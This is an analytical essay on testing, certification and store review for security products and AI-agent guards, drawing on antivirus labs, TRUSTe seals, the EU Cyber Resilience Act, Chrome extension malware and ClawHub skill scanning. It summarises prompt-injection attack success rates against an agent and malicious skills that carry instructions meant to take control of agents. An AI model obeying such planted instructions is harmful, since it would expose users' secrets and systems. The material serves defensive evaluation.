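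Vendors generally pay the laboratories, for example to enter a series of tests or to use the awards in advertising. Laboratories therefore have a reason to keep vendors happy, though they would also lose business if nobody believed their results. AMTSO, the industry body that drafted the guidelines for testing agent security products, has a standard meant to keep such tests fair. A laboratory that follows it publishes its plan in advance and lets vendors comment. AMTSO's *AV-Comparatives* (2025), the public entry for one test, names the laboratory, the 19 vendors and the publication date. The standard makes a test easier to check but doesn't set a passing score.

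### What a score near 100% tells a buyer

Scores for the leading products are so close that false alarms can decide the awards. PC Gamer's *Independent antivirus testing lab releases a new real-world protection report* describes an older test in which Microsoft Defender blocked 99.8% of the malware. That was good enough for the highest award, but Defender got the second-highest because it raised more false alarms than the best products.

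Differences between test scores close to 100% usually mean little. If one product misses 1 threat in 500 and another misses 3, they score 99.8% and 99.4%. If two equally good products missed four threats between them, the split would be at least that uneven by chance about 62% of the time. A buyer should treat the two products as equal and choose on price, false alarms or privacy.

The tests are much better at identifying bad products. A fake antivirus program that detects nothing would fail, and a product that stopped 85% of threats would stand out from one that stopped 99%. A product with a high score may still protect users less well at home, where the antivirus in the Montreal trial did worse than in the laboratories. The score also doesn't reflect what the vendor does with its customers' data.

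Buyers often see only a logo on the box or website. AV-TEST, a German laboratory, supplies such logos to vendors for publicity. It states that its certificate applies to the tested version at the time of testing, but a buyer who sees the logo two years later may not know that the product has changed many times since.

### The version that Qihoo sent to the laboratories

A test is of little use if the vendor sends the laboratory a better product than it sells. On 30 April 2015, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and the British testing organisation Virus Bulletin accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of doing this and withdrew all the awards they had given it that year.

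Qihoo's antivirus contained four detection engines, including one licensed from Bitdefender. According to the testing laboratories' joint statement, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*, every version Qihoo submitted for testing had Bitdefender's engine turned on and Qihoo's own engine turned off. The Register reported in *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015) that customers received the opposite settings by default. The laboratories said the customers' settings would give considerably less protection and probably more false alarms.

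Qihoo denied shipping a different version to customers and stopped taking part in the three laboratories' tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. It also argued that all Chinese antivirus companies adjusted their software for Western laboratories, because Westerners behave differently online (Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*). That would be a reason to sell Western customers a different version, but it doesn't justify giving a laboratory settings that few customers had. Within days the laboratories also withdrew awards from another Chinese company, Tencent, over changes that seemed designed to improve its test results.

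Some of the altered Qihoo versions came from parts of the company's websites that appeared to be public, so downloading a product from the vendor's site isn't enough to rule out this kind of cheating. Testers have to get the product the way customers do and compare its settings with those on customers' copies.

Cheating could be easier with a guard that makes its decisions on the vendor's server. The vendor could recognise the laboratory's account and send its tool calls to a slower, more accurate model, even though the program on the laboratory's computer would be identical to everyone else's. The laboratory could check for this by buying several accounts under ordinary customers' names and comparing their results with those from its official account.

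### Seals on untrustworthy websites

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed on their registration and payment pages. Microsoft and eBay used one. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it.

Neither visitors nor TRUSTe could easily tell which sites were safe, so Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems tested websites. They entered a new email address in each registration form and counted the messages that arrived. They also installed each program that a site offered on a separate virtual computer, then looked for spyware. Edelman compared these ratings with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a competitor, BBBOnLine, for about 529,000 of the most visited sites.

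| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 had bad ratings, when about 23 would have if they had been as safe as the rest. One of them, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a new email address used to sign up received 485 messages a week. Another, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that was known to install itself without consent and that disguised itself as a printer driver to avoid removal.

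One possible explanation is that sites with seals were more complicated and so had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman checked this by looking only at sites with registration forms or downloads. The difference was smaller but still statistically significant.

A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe never promised to prevent. TRUSTe had no rule against bundling spyware or sending hundreds of emails, and was mainly concerned with whether a site disclosed how it used personal information. The study therefore shows that the seal was a bad guide to the dangers most visitors cared about, but not that TRUSTe's members broke its rules. Edelman also sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, which offered a competing way to judge websites.

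Responding to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. This doesn't answer the criticism, because TRUSTe could have rejected some applicants and improved the rest while still attracting an unusually bad group.

TRUSTe took little action against members after certifying them. Edelman found a report that it had revoked only two certifications in ten years. Between January 2003 and the time of the study, TRUSTe dealt with 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Members paid up to $7,999 a year, so TRUSTe would have lost money by expelling one. In its terms, TRUSTe even told users not to rely on its certifications.

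The seal may have survived because its early members gave it a good reputation that later ones could benefit from. Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among the 61 members of July 1998, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members of January 2006 were untrustworthy. (The 5.4% in the table covers only the members among the most visited sites.) The trend is uncertain because Edelman had no old safety ratings and applied recent ones to the earlier lists.

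BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, checked applicants more thoroughly. It required them to belong to a local branch and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and it evaluated them in detail. Edelman thinks this explains its better result, but the evidence is weak. Only three of its 287 sites had bad ratings, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%, a range that includes the 2.5% for other sites. The checks were also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

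### TRUSTe's missed reviews

TRUSTe said on its website that it rechecked every company with a seal each year. According to the FTC (2015), TRUSTe failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The agency also accused TRUSTe of misrepresenting itself as a non-profit. TRUSTe said the missed reviews made up less than 10% of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. Consumer groups called this far too little to deter others. The FTC replied that the sum was a significant portion of what TRUSTe had received for reviews it didn't carry out (MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*). Even so, a certifier has little financial reason to do every review if it expects to pay back only part of its fees, years later and only if it is caught.

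The missed reviews probably don't explain Edelman's result. TRUSTe did more than 90% of its annual reviews, if its figure is right, and those reviews didn't cover spyware or junk mail.

### When a seal should raise trust

Suppose there are 1,000 guards, of which 600 are sound. A seal goes to 30% of the sound guards and 45% of the unsound ones, which is 180 of each. A guard with the seal therefore has a 50% chance of being sound, compared with 60% for a guard picked at random. Of the 640 guards without a seal, 420 (66%) are sound, so a buyer who knew these figures would avoid the seal.

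For a seal to raise a buyer's trust, sound guards must be more likely to have it than unsound ones:

*P*(seal | sound) > *P*(seal | unsound)

Edelman derives this condition from Bayes' rule, and it doesn't depend on how many guards are sound. TRUSTe's seal did not meet the condition, because about 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites carried it, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

Each of these probabilities depends on how many sellers apply and how many applicants pass. In the example, suppose that 30% of the sellers of sound guards apply and all of them pass, while 90% of the sellers of unsound guards apply and half of them pass. The test is better than nothing, because it fails half the unsound guards it tests and none of the sound ones. But the seal still misleads buyers, because sellers of unsound guards are three times as likely to apply. The table shows two ways to fix this.

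| Arrangement | Sound guards with seal | Unsound guards with seal | Chance that a sealed guard is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers choose whether to apply; half of unsound applicants pass | 30% | 45% | 50% |
| Sellers choose whether to apply; a tenth of unsound applicants pass | 30% | 9% | 83% |
| Laboratory tests every guard; half of unsound guards pass | 100% | 50% | 75% |

A stricter test helps buyers even if the worst sellers are the most eager to apply. Testing every guard also helps, even with a mediocre test, and it makes the lack of a seal informative, since every guard without one in the last row is unsound.

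The strict seal could also bring sound guards back to the earlier market, where they cost sellers 8, were worth 10 to buyers and disappeared once their share fell below 80%. If 83% of sealed guards are sound, buyers would pay 8.33 for one, leaving the seller a profit of 0.33 per copy. An inspection costing 5,000 would then pay for itself only for guards with more than 15,000 customers. Small sellers and volunteers might not be able to afford it, even if their guards were good.

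### Tests and standards for agent guards

Laboratory testing of agent guards was at an early stage in late 2026. On 20 November, the Agent Security Index still marked the guards it listed "Lab: pending". AMTSO's guidelines for testing agent products were a draft. The comparison of prompt-injection detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On* comes closer to an independent product test, but it covers only one component of a guard.

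Vendors also publish their own measurements. According to the Agent Security Index, the security company Lasso says its new guard makes each decision in under five milliseconds on an ordinary processor. A buyer can use that figure to estimate the delay the guard adds, but it doesn't show how many attacks the guard misses.

According to the index, F5, which sells a guard, publishes two leaderboards for the security of AI models. These may help someone choose a model, but they don't compare guards. F5 also has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside protection. A leaderboard for guards would need to be run by an organization that doesn't sell them, using attacks that vendors can't study in advance.

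In January 2025, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported a test that shows why new attacks matter. The agent they tested used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's leading models. The strongest attack from a public set succeeded 11% of the time, while the best new attack that specialists wrote for that agent succeeded 81% of the time. The model is now old and the test involved no guard, but a guard that does well against published attacks could likewise fail against new ones.

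AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that combines certification with insurance. This gives the company the financial stake in strict testing that Schneier's readers thought computer security lacked. But the certificate covers an agent together with the controls around it, so it doesn't show how much protection a particular guard would add to someone else's agent.

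### What the EU's law requires of security software

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Makers of most products can assess their own compliance. The rules are stricter for "important" products, which the Act divides into two classes.

Antivirus programs, password managers and VPNs are in class I. Their makers may assess their own products only if they fully apply an approved European standard or certification scheme. Otherwise they need an outside assessor. Firewalls and systems that detect or prevent intrusions are in class II, and their makers need an outside assessor or a European certificate either way. However, makers of open-source products in either class may do their own assessment if they publish the technical documentation.

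The requirements would address several of the problems above. A product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale and must collect only the data it needs for its purpose. Its maker must fix flaws without delay and, where technically feasible, supply security fixes separately from new features. A user could then install a guard's security fixes immediately and wait before accepting other changes.

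The rule on data may be weaker than it sounds, because the Act defines a product's purpose by what the maker says in its instructions and advertising. Urban VPN said on its consent screen that it processed AI chats to protect users. A regulator would have to decide whether that protection required copying whole conversations, and selling those conversations for marketing would be hard to justify as protection.

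The law does not require a test of how well a security product protects its user. The European standards organisation ETSI has drafted a standard for antivirus software, *Cybersecurity requirements for software that searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software* (2026), which covers malware detection functions "only to the extent that they influence the product's attack surface" and other aspects of the product's own security. An antivirus program that missed half of all malware could meet this standard if the program itself were secure.

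Software makers show compliance with the CE mark, which they put on their website or on a formal declaration, but buyers will find it hard to interpret. An outside assessor's number appears beside the mark only if the assessor approved the maker's whole quality system. If the assessor examined the product's design instead, the mark looks the same as one a maker awarded itself, and a buyer would have to read the declaration to tell them apart.

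### When the law applies, and to which guards

The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless their makers substantially modify them after that date. Guards change so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long.

One duty already covers older products. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, or of a severe security incident. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report later, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). If the authorities publish totals for each type of product, these reports could eventually provide some of the missing figures on how often guards harm their users.

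The first supporting standard, on general principles, came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 are in preparation (European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). A maker can rely on a standard as proof of compliance only once the EU's Official Journal has cited it. The journal had cited none by 11 November, according to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu. If the antivirus standard isn't ready in time, makers of class I products may need outside assessors.

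The European Union's *Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025) describes each category in more detail. It mentions browsers with built-in AI agents but doesn't name guards for agents, so readers have to infer a guard's category from the descriptions of older products.

| Type of guard | Closest description | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Antivirus, which searches devices for malicious software or code | Class I |
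| Gateway | Firewall, including application firewalls and filters | Class II |
| Checking plugin | Intrusion prevention on a single computer | Class II, or an ordinary product if tool calls don't count as traffic |
| Instructions in a skill | None | Possibly outside the law, which defines software as computer code |

Skills are the most doubtful case. A guard that consists only of plain-language instructions may not count as software, although any scripts that come with it would. Skills could therefore face the fewest legal checks, even though they are the easiest type of guard to write and copy.

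The Act covers free products if a business supplies them in the course of commercial activity. HOL gives its guard away but sells cloud plans, so the Act probably applies to it. HOL could still do its own assessment because the guard is open source. A volunteer with no commercial activity would probably fall outside the Act. In July 2026 the Commission issued guidance on open-source software and on services that run on a maker's server, with 67 practical examples (European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

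The rules for the same protection can also depend on who supplies it, because a product's class depends on its core function. Including a firewall as one component doesn't put the whole product in class II, so a company that sells a separate gateway might need an outside assessor, while a harness maker that builds in the same filter might not. This could give built-in protection an advantage unrelated to its quality.

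### What made the tests more useful than the seal

The antivirus laboratories and TRUSTe both took money from the companies they judged, so payment doesn't explain the difference between the laboratories' tests and TRUSTe's seal. The laboratories still withdrew Qihoo's awards, while TRUSTe rarely expelled anyone.

The most important difference is that the laboratories observed what a product did, while TRUSTe relied mostly on what websites said about themselves. SiteAdvisor found the junk mail and spyware because it registered with the sites and installed their programs. The equivalent test for a guard is to run attacks against an agent and record every connection the guard makes.

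The laboratories also published comparisons, so a buyer could see that a product had done badly or raised too many false alarms. Most websites never applied for TRUSTe's seal, so visitors could learn little from its absence. To avoid the same problem, a guard laboratory should choose the guards itself, for example by testing the 50 with the most users, and publish every result. If vendors can withdraw after seeing a bad score, the published list will again consist of sellers who expected to look good.

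A basic test wouldn't need many attacks. A guard that misses 5% of attacks has less than a 5% chance of stopping 59 in a row, so a perfect score on 59 varied attacks would be good evidence that the guard being tested misses fewer than 5% of attacks of that kind. Equally good evidence that it misses fewer than 1% would take 299 attacks. The laboratory would have to write new attacks for each round, or vendors would adjust their guards to the old ones.

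Test results also need a version number and an expiry date. If a vendor releases a new version every week and a laboratory tests twice a year, 50 of the year's 52 versions go untested. The laboratory could run a short automated test on every release and save the full test for major changes. If a guard relies on the vendor's server, the laboratory would also have to repeat the short test on a schedule, because the vendor can change the server without releasing a new version.

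## Do store reviews, badges and platform rules keep bad guards out?

A laboratory can publish a guard's bad test results, but it can't stop anyone from installing the guard. A store's operator can refuse to list a guard, limit what it can access, mark it with a badge or a warning, and sometimes disable it on users' machines. Browser makers have tried all of these measures with extensions, and researchers have measured some of the results, but not separately for guards, so most of the evidence is about add-ons in general.

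### How long malware stays in Chrome's store

Google reviews extensions before listing them in the Chrome Web Store. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015), written by Google staff, reports that the company's detection system caught 96.5% of malicious extensions. Over three years, Google found 9,523 of them, nearly a tenth of everything submitted, and removed half within 25 minutes of their creation. Fewer than 100 escaped immediate detection.

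Later studies by outsiders found much worse results. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, examined 10,426 extensions that Google removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023. On average, 380 days passed between an extension's last update and its removal. Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, followed the store for four years and estimated that malware lasted a median of 282 days. Of all the extensions Google took down, including those that broke milder rules, 13% were gone within a month and 59% lasted more than a year.

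Both sets of figures could be right. The outsiders collected their data with programs that visited the store once a day, which would have missed most extensions that Google removed within 25 minutes and all those it rejected before listing. Their figures therefore describe the malware that got past the first check. Google's figures are also more than a decade old.

The 380-day average is also uncertain. Hsu and colleagues call it a lower bound because an extension may have been harmful before its last update. But an extension that takes instructions from a server, as Clean Master did, can turn harmful long after its last update, and its count of days would then be too high.

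Users gave little warning that an extension was malicious. Among extensions with ratings, the median score was 4.997 out of 5 for malware and 5 for extensions with no known problem. About half of the malicious extensions had no ratings, so fake reviews probably don't explain the result. A quarter of the malicious extensions had more than 5,000 users, so many people had the chance to complain.

### Copies and repeat offenders

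A store keeps records of every publisher and program it has removed, so it should be able to recognise them when they return. Google seems to have made little use of these records. Hsu and colleagues found 30 developers who had each published more than 100 malicious extensions. One had 1,041 extensions removed for malware and still had 434 others in the store.

Moreno and colleagues built a tool that groups extensions by how they behave and treats a whole group as suspect if Google has removed one of its members. By this measure, 86% of the rule-breaking extensions closely resembled one that Google had already taken down, and 17,021 suspects were still in the store in March 2024. These are rough estimates, since the tool correctly judged about 83% of the test pairs. Most of the largest groups were also wallpaper extensions, which Google bans for being repetitive even if they are harmless.

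The evidence on repeat offenders is stronger because it relies less on the tool. Moreno and colleagues identified 6,156 publishers with more than one extension that Google had removed. Of these, 663 still had a suspect extension in the store, although under Google's rules, repeated violations lead to suspension.

Identity checks make it harder for a banned publisher to return under a new name, but Google was still listing extensions from accounts it knew had broken the rules. It could have suspended those accounts without knowing anyone's real name, which weakens the case for identity checks as a remedy. The checks also don't stop someone who hijacks an honest developer's account, and they exclude volunteers who prefer to stay anonymous.

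An extension removed from one store for malware can also stay available in another. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) found 11 malicious extensions in Microsoft's Edge store whose Chrome versions Google had removed for malware. They had almost 134,000 users and had stayed on Edge for an average of 551 days after Google's removals. In December 2025 the researchers reported the seven that were still available and malicious, and Microsoft confirmed five and removed them within a day. Eleven is a small number, but the researchers could compare only about 6,000 pairs of extensions. Microsoft could have made the same comparison itself.

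Removing an extension from a store doesn't delete the copies people have installed. According to Moreno and colleagues, Chrome has, since version 117, therefore disabled extensions that Google labels as malware and shown a warning about others that Google has taken down. Disabling a guard that steals data would stop the theft, but only after Google found out about it. It would also remove any protection the guard provided, so a harness that disabled guards in this way would need to tell the user that the agent was now unguarded.

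### Limits on permissions

Hsu and colleagues found that malicious extensions requested a median of four browser functions, compared with one for extensions with no known problem. But extensions with accidental security flaws also requested a median of four, and guards need wide access to work, so a long list of permissions isn't a good reason to reject an extension.

Criminals may also adapt to such a rule. Google reviews extensions more closely if they ask for access to every website. Malicious extensions tended to list individual Google addresses instead, and a quarter of them listed 198 or more. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the extensions' developers did this to avoid the closer review.

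A platform can also limit what every add-on can do. Until 2017, a Firefox add-on could take almost full control of the browser, so Mozilla had people review each one before release, and developers sometimes waited months. According to Mozilla's *Openness and security* (2020), a new extension system then reduced the damage add-ons could cause, and Mozilla switched to automated checks that usually took a few hours, with human review possible at any time afterwards. Mozilla gave no figures for malware before and after the change, but its experience suggests that strict limits on access can make a store more open, because reviewers have less to worry about.

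### Mozilla's Recommended extensions

Mozilla kept full human review for a small group called Recommended extensions. Staff security experts examine each candidate before it gets the badge and every new version before release. Mozilla's *Recommended extensions* says this can take up to two weeks. The developer must keep maintaining the extension, and Mozilla can withdraw the badge if the developer stops or a better alternative appears. Developers can't pay to join, according to Mozilla's *About Add-on Badges*, so Mozilla doesn't have TRUSTe's financial reason to keep a bad member.

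These rules would address several of the failures described in earlier sections. Google's "Featured" badge stayed on Urban VPN while the extension copied AI chats, but by reviewing every version, Mozilla could catch such a change before users received it. A hijacker would also have to get a malicious release past a reviewer.

The main drawback is that few extensions can take part. In 2020, just over 100 of the more than 20,000 extensions in Mozilla's store were Recommended. The store received more than 20,000 new versions a month, so if a careful review took an hour, Mozilla would need about 125 full-time reviewers to examine them all. Mozilla also wants Recommended extensions to suit a general, international audience, which could exclude a good guard made for one programming tool.

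All other extensions carried a warning that Mozilla couldn't guarantee their safety. Developers complained that the warning put people off, and some asked whether they could request a review. They had a point, since a warning on more than 99% of extensions doesn't help anyone tell a safe extension from a malicious one.

Mozilla's Recommended program is well designed, but its effect on safety is unknown because Mozilla hasn't published a comparison of how often Recommended and other extensions turn out to be harmful. Even if Recommended extensions did better, part of the reason might be that Mozilla chose developers who were already reliable.

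### The Microsoft Virus Initiative

Microsoft has special entry rules for security products. Makers of antivirus software can apply to join the Microsoft Virus Initiative (MVI), which gives them technical documents, early notice of changes to Windows and access to some of its protected features. For example, a company must be a member for its antivirus software to start at the earliest stage of booting, before most other programs.

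Microsoft says an applicant must already sell a product that detects, prevents and removes malware in real time. The company must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, be active in the industry and have a good reputation. At least one approved laboratory must have certified the product within the last 12 months. Accepted results include an "Approved" rating in AV-Comparatives' Real-World Protection Test and a score of at least 98.5% from SKD Labs.

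The yearly certificate deals with part of the problem Edelman found with voluntary seals. A company that expects to do badly can't skip testing if it wants these Windows features. But it can still choose the laboratory that suits it best, and a certificate for stopping malware wouldn't reveal a case like Avast's.

Newcomers may struggle to meet these requirements, because a company has to sell a working product and build a reputation before it can use the features that members already have. A volunteer who writes a good guard for an agent probably couldn't meet similar conditions.

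### What changed after the CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 led Microsoft to add rules about how MVI members release their software. MVI 3.0, the new version, requires members to release updates gradually, watch for problems and test their incident response plans, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). An update goes to one small group of computers, called a ring, before the next.

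CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and waited two hours before sending it to more, about 85,000 would have crashed. But gradual release delays protection against new malware for customers who get updates later.

Microsoft is also building a way for security products to run outside the kernel, so that a crash is less likely to bring down the whole computer. It promised a few companies a first trial version in July 2025. About a dozen of the initiative's roughly 100 members were working closely on the project, according to Channel Dive, and customers might have to wait years for the results.

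Security products protect less well outside the kernel. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows expert, told Cybersecurity Dive that a product in the kernel can stop a program before it does anything, while one outside learns about the program only after it has started. Malware would also be able to interfere more easily with a product outside the kernel. In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security Exec Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment Practices*, David Weston, who runs Windows security at Microsoft, pointed out that a faulty product can disable a computer from outside the kernel too, for example by deleting a system file. He considered safe updating the most important change.

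Weston said in 2025 that dozens of companies had met the new requirements and that any company that didn't would lose its access. Large outages are so uncommon that it is too early to say whether the rules have made them rarer. Microsoft could publish a more useful measure, such as how many faulty updates members stopped during the first stage of release.

### When the platform sells a competing product

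Microsoft sells Defender, which competes with products from companies that must follow Microsoft's rules. In CRN's *Microsoft’s Position As OS, Security Software Provider Looms Over MSP Landscape*, Adam Winston of the security company WatchGuard said Microsoft could make its rivals' products worse by shutting them out of the kernel. Dave Baggett, the head of an email security company, said he couldn't protect people with personal Outlook.com accounts because Microsoft provides no way to access their mail.

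Microsoft replied that it supports a level playing field and that other companies can still use the kernel. Weston said Microsoft treats Defender like any other vendor's product. Defender's share of the market for security software on companies' devices rose from 25.8% in 2023 to 28.6% in 2024, according to figures CRN cites from the research company IDC. Winston admitted that Defender has also improved, so that growth doesn't show unfair treatment.

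Winston described something Microsoft could do, and neither he nor Baggett gave an example of the initiative's rules excluding a better product. But outsiders can't easily check Microsoft's assurances, because members must sign non-disclosure agreements and Microsoft declined to answer even basic questions from Cybersecurity Dive about the kernel project. A requirement to have a certificate from an outside laboratory is harder to apply unfairly than a requirement to have a "positive reputation", which Microsoft judges itself.

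The same conflict exists for agents. Anthropic and OpenAI make harnesses with their own protections and also run directories where developers may want to list competing guards. They could reduce suspicion by publishing the tests a guard must pass and letting someone else run them.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub, the store for OpenClaw add-ons, began with much looser rules. In early February 2026, Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reported that 341 of the store's 2,857 skills were malicious, or about 12%. An AI agent helped search the store, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. All but six of the malicious skills seemed to come from one campaign. They included 29 whose names imitated ClawHub's, and others that claimed to summarise videos or keep software up to date.

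By 16 February the store had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, or nearly 8%. Some posed as security scanners, so users looking for a guard could have installed a malicious skill instead. The percentages are shares of listings, not installations, and a single campaign can publish hundreds of near-identical skills that few people use. Koi also used the findings to promote its own guard skill, though it gave ClawHub the full list of malicious skills.

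Reports like Koi's led OpenClaw to add VirusTotal scans and daily rescans, which its maintainers called "not a silver bullet", according to The Hacker News (2026). Moreno and colleagues found that VirusTotal had no record of 95% of the 5,647 Chrome extensions that Google had labelled as malware. ClawHub avoids that gap by uploading every file. But more than half of the malicious extensions that VirusTotal did have on record had no detections.

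In June 2026 OpenClaw expanded the process. Three scanners now examine each new version of a skill. One is VirusTotal, another checks the code for dangerous patterns, and the third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, also looks for hidden instructions and for behaviour that doesn't match the skill's stated purpose. An AI agent reads their findings, considers the publisher's history and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Users can read the result on a card that also describes where the skill came from and what it can do.

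OpenClaw published the results for 67,453 skills, which few stores have done.

| Scanner | Share of all skills flagged | Share of the 206 "malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.75% | 72.8% |
| SkillSpector | 48.71% | 6.8% |

SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills but only 14 of the 206 that the process finally labelled malicious. A skill it flagged was therefore about one-seventh as likely as the average skill to get that label. SkillSpector may still be useful, because it looks for broader risks, such as a well-meant skill that could delete important data. The final label is also not an independent check on the scanners, because the AI agent saw all three scanners' findings before it decided.

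The three scanners rarely agreed. Only 468 skills, or 0.69%, were flagged by all three. OpenClaw argues that each scanner detects a different kind of risk, which is plausible, but they could also disagree because they make different mistakes. To find out, OpenClaw would need people to examine a random sample of skills.

The final process labelled 25,504 skills suspicious, about 38% of the total. If more than a third of the store's skills carry a warning, many users will probably learn to ignore the warnings.

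### Scanners and honest guards

False alarms may be especially common for guards. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a November 2026 scan of the skills, plugins and settings used at Workloft, a small company. Alfred and Bob ran SkillSpector without its optional language-model check. It produced 276 serious findings, but when they examined each one, none was malicious. The scanner had flagged Workloft's own security hooks because they contained the patterns of passwords and keys that they were meant to block. It had also flagged skills that quoted a typical malicious instruction to warn the agent against it.

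The scanner blocked nine of ten harmful skills that Alfred and Bob wrote as a test. Ten cases is a small sample, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. A store that rejected every skill with a serious finding could catch a lot of malware, but it would also reject honest guards for containing examples of the attacks they detect. Someone would have to review those cases by hand.

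Scanners also missed dangerous skills in 2026. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a security company got its own test skill past the leading scanners. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. OpenClaw deleted the five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. In November, *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) described a malicious skill on another site, skills.sh, whose listing displayed passes from three separate security audits. Audits that look for the same things can all miss the same attack, so three passes may be weaker evidence than a user would reasonably assume.

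### Comparing a skill's description with its behaviour

Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* describes a check that compares a publisher's description of a skill with what the skill can do, using a fixed list of 29 capabilities such as reading files, using passwords and sending data over the network. This check could suit guards better than a search for suspicious features.

For each skill, the check lists the capabilities declared in the description and those found in the code and in the instructions to the agent. Ordinary programs analyse the code, while a language model reads the plain-language parts and must point to the passage that supports each claim. A capability is undeclared if it appears in the code or instructions but not in the description. The check also records declared capabilities that the skill never uses, but these almost always come from leftover template text.

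For example, a guard might declare that it reads files and looks up web addresses online. If its code also reads login keys, the check reports that undeclared access. The guard would pass if it declared all three, because this method doesn't penalize wide access that the publisher discloses.

Unit 42 ran the check on 49,943 OpenClaw skills in early 2026, and 80% had at least one mismatch. It used fixed rules and a language model to sort about 164,000 mismatches by likely cause, and attributed 81% to developer oversights and 19% to bad intent. The share attributed to bad intent was 96% for instructions that try to take control of the agent and 56% for undeclared use of passwords and keys, but only 10% for reading and writing files.

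A store could use these differences to decide which skills people should review. Unit 42 says that 2,490 skills, or 5%, contain chains of capabilities serious enough for mandatory review, such as reading a secret and then sending it away. At an hour each, one person working full-time would need about 16 months to review those, compared with 26 years for the whole store.

These skills are only candidates, because Unit 42 didn't run them to confirm that they do harm. It also says that the check can miss disguised code, and that an attacker who understood the method could write a description to confuse it. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products for this kind of problem.

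Another limit is that the method tests only whether a description is complete, not whether the user should accept what it describes. A guard that openly sends every tool call to its vendor would pass, whatever the vendor then did with the data. Urban VPN disclosed that it processed AI chats, so a check of its consent screen against its code might have found little wrong.

### The old ChatGPT plugins and the new directories

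OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins of 2023 and 2024 had tighter rules than most agent add-ons have now. OpenAI reviewed each plugin before listing it. Developers had to list the operations their plugin offered, and ChatGPT could call only those. A restaurant-booking plugin could receive whatever ChatGPT sent it but couldn't open the user's files, because its code ran on the developer's server.

The list of operations therefore limited what a plugin could do, while a skill's description usually doesn't limit the skill. If a skill is described as formatting documents but the harness lets it run commands, the description doesn't stop it from reading login keys. The limit also meant that a plugin couldn't have served as a safety checker, which has to see the calls an agent makes to other tools. A plugin's developer could also change what the server did after the review.

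OpenAI kept part of this approach for ChatGPT apps, which it began accepting in late 2025. Its guidelines required developers to verify their identity and submit each app for review. Once OpenAI had listed an app, the developer couldn't add or change its tools without another review. As with the old plugins, developers could still change the code behind an otherwise unchanged tool.

Claude Code plugins have more freedom and are checked less. In August 2026, Red Hat described a marketplace with no central vetting, no code signing and no sandbox, where users have to trust both the developer and everything involved in producing a release. A malicious plugin could do a lot of damage because it runs with all of the user's access. Red Hat also said that plugins have no version pinning, but this is too strong, since Claude Code already had pins.

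A listing in Anthropic's official marketplace doesn't mean Anthropic takes responsibility for how a plugin behaves. Researchers at Pluto Security reported that Hookify, a listed plugin, could let a project's files influence the agent. According to Red Hat, Anthropic closed the report on the grounds that users accept a folder's instructions when they choose to trust it. The rule is consistent, but many users probably don't realise they are agreeing to it.

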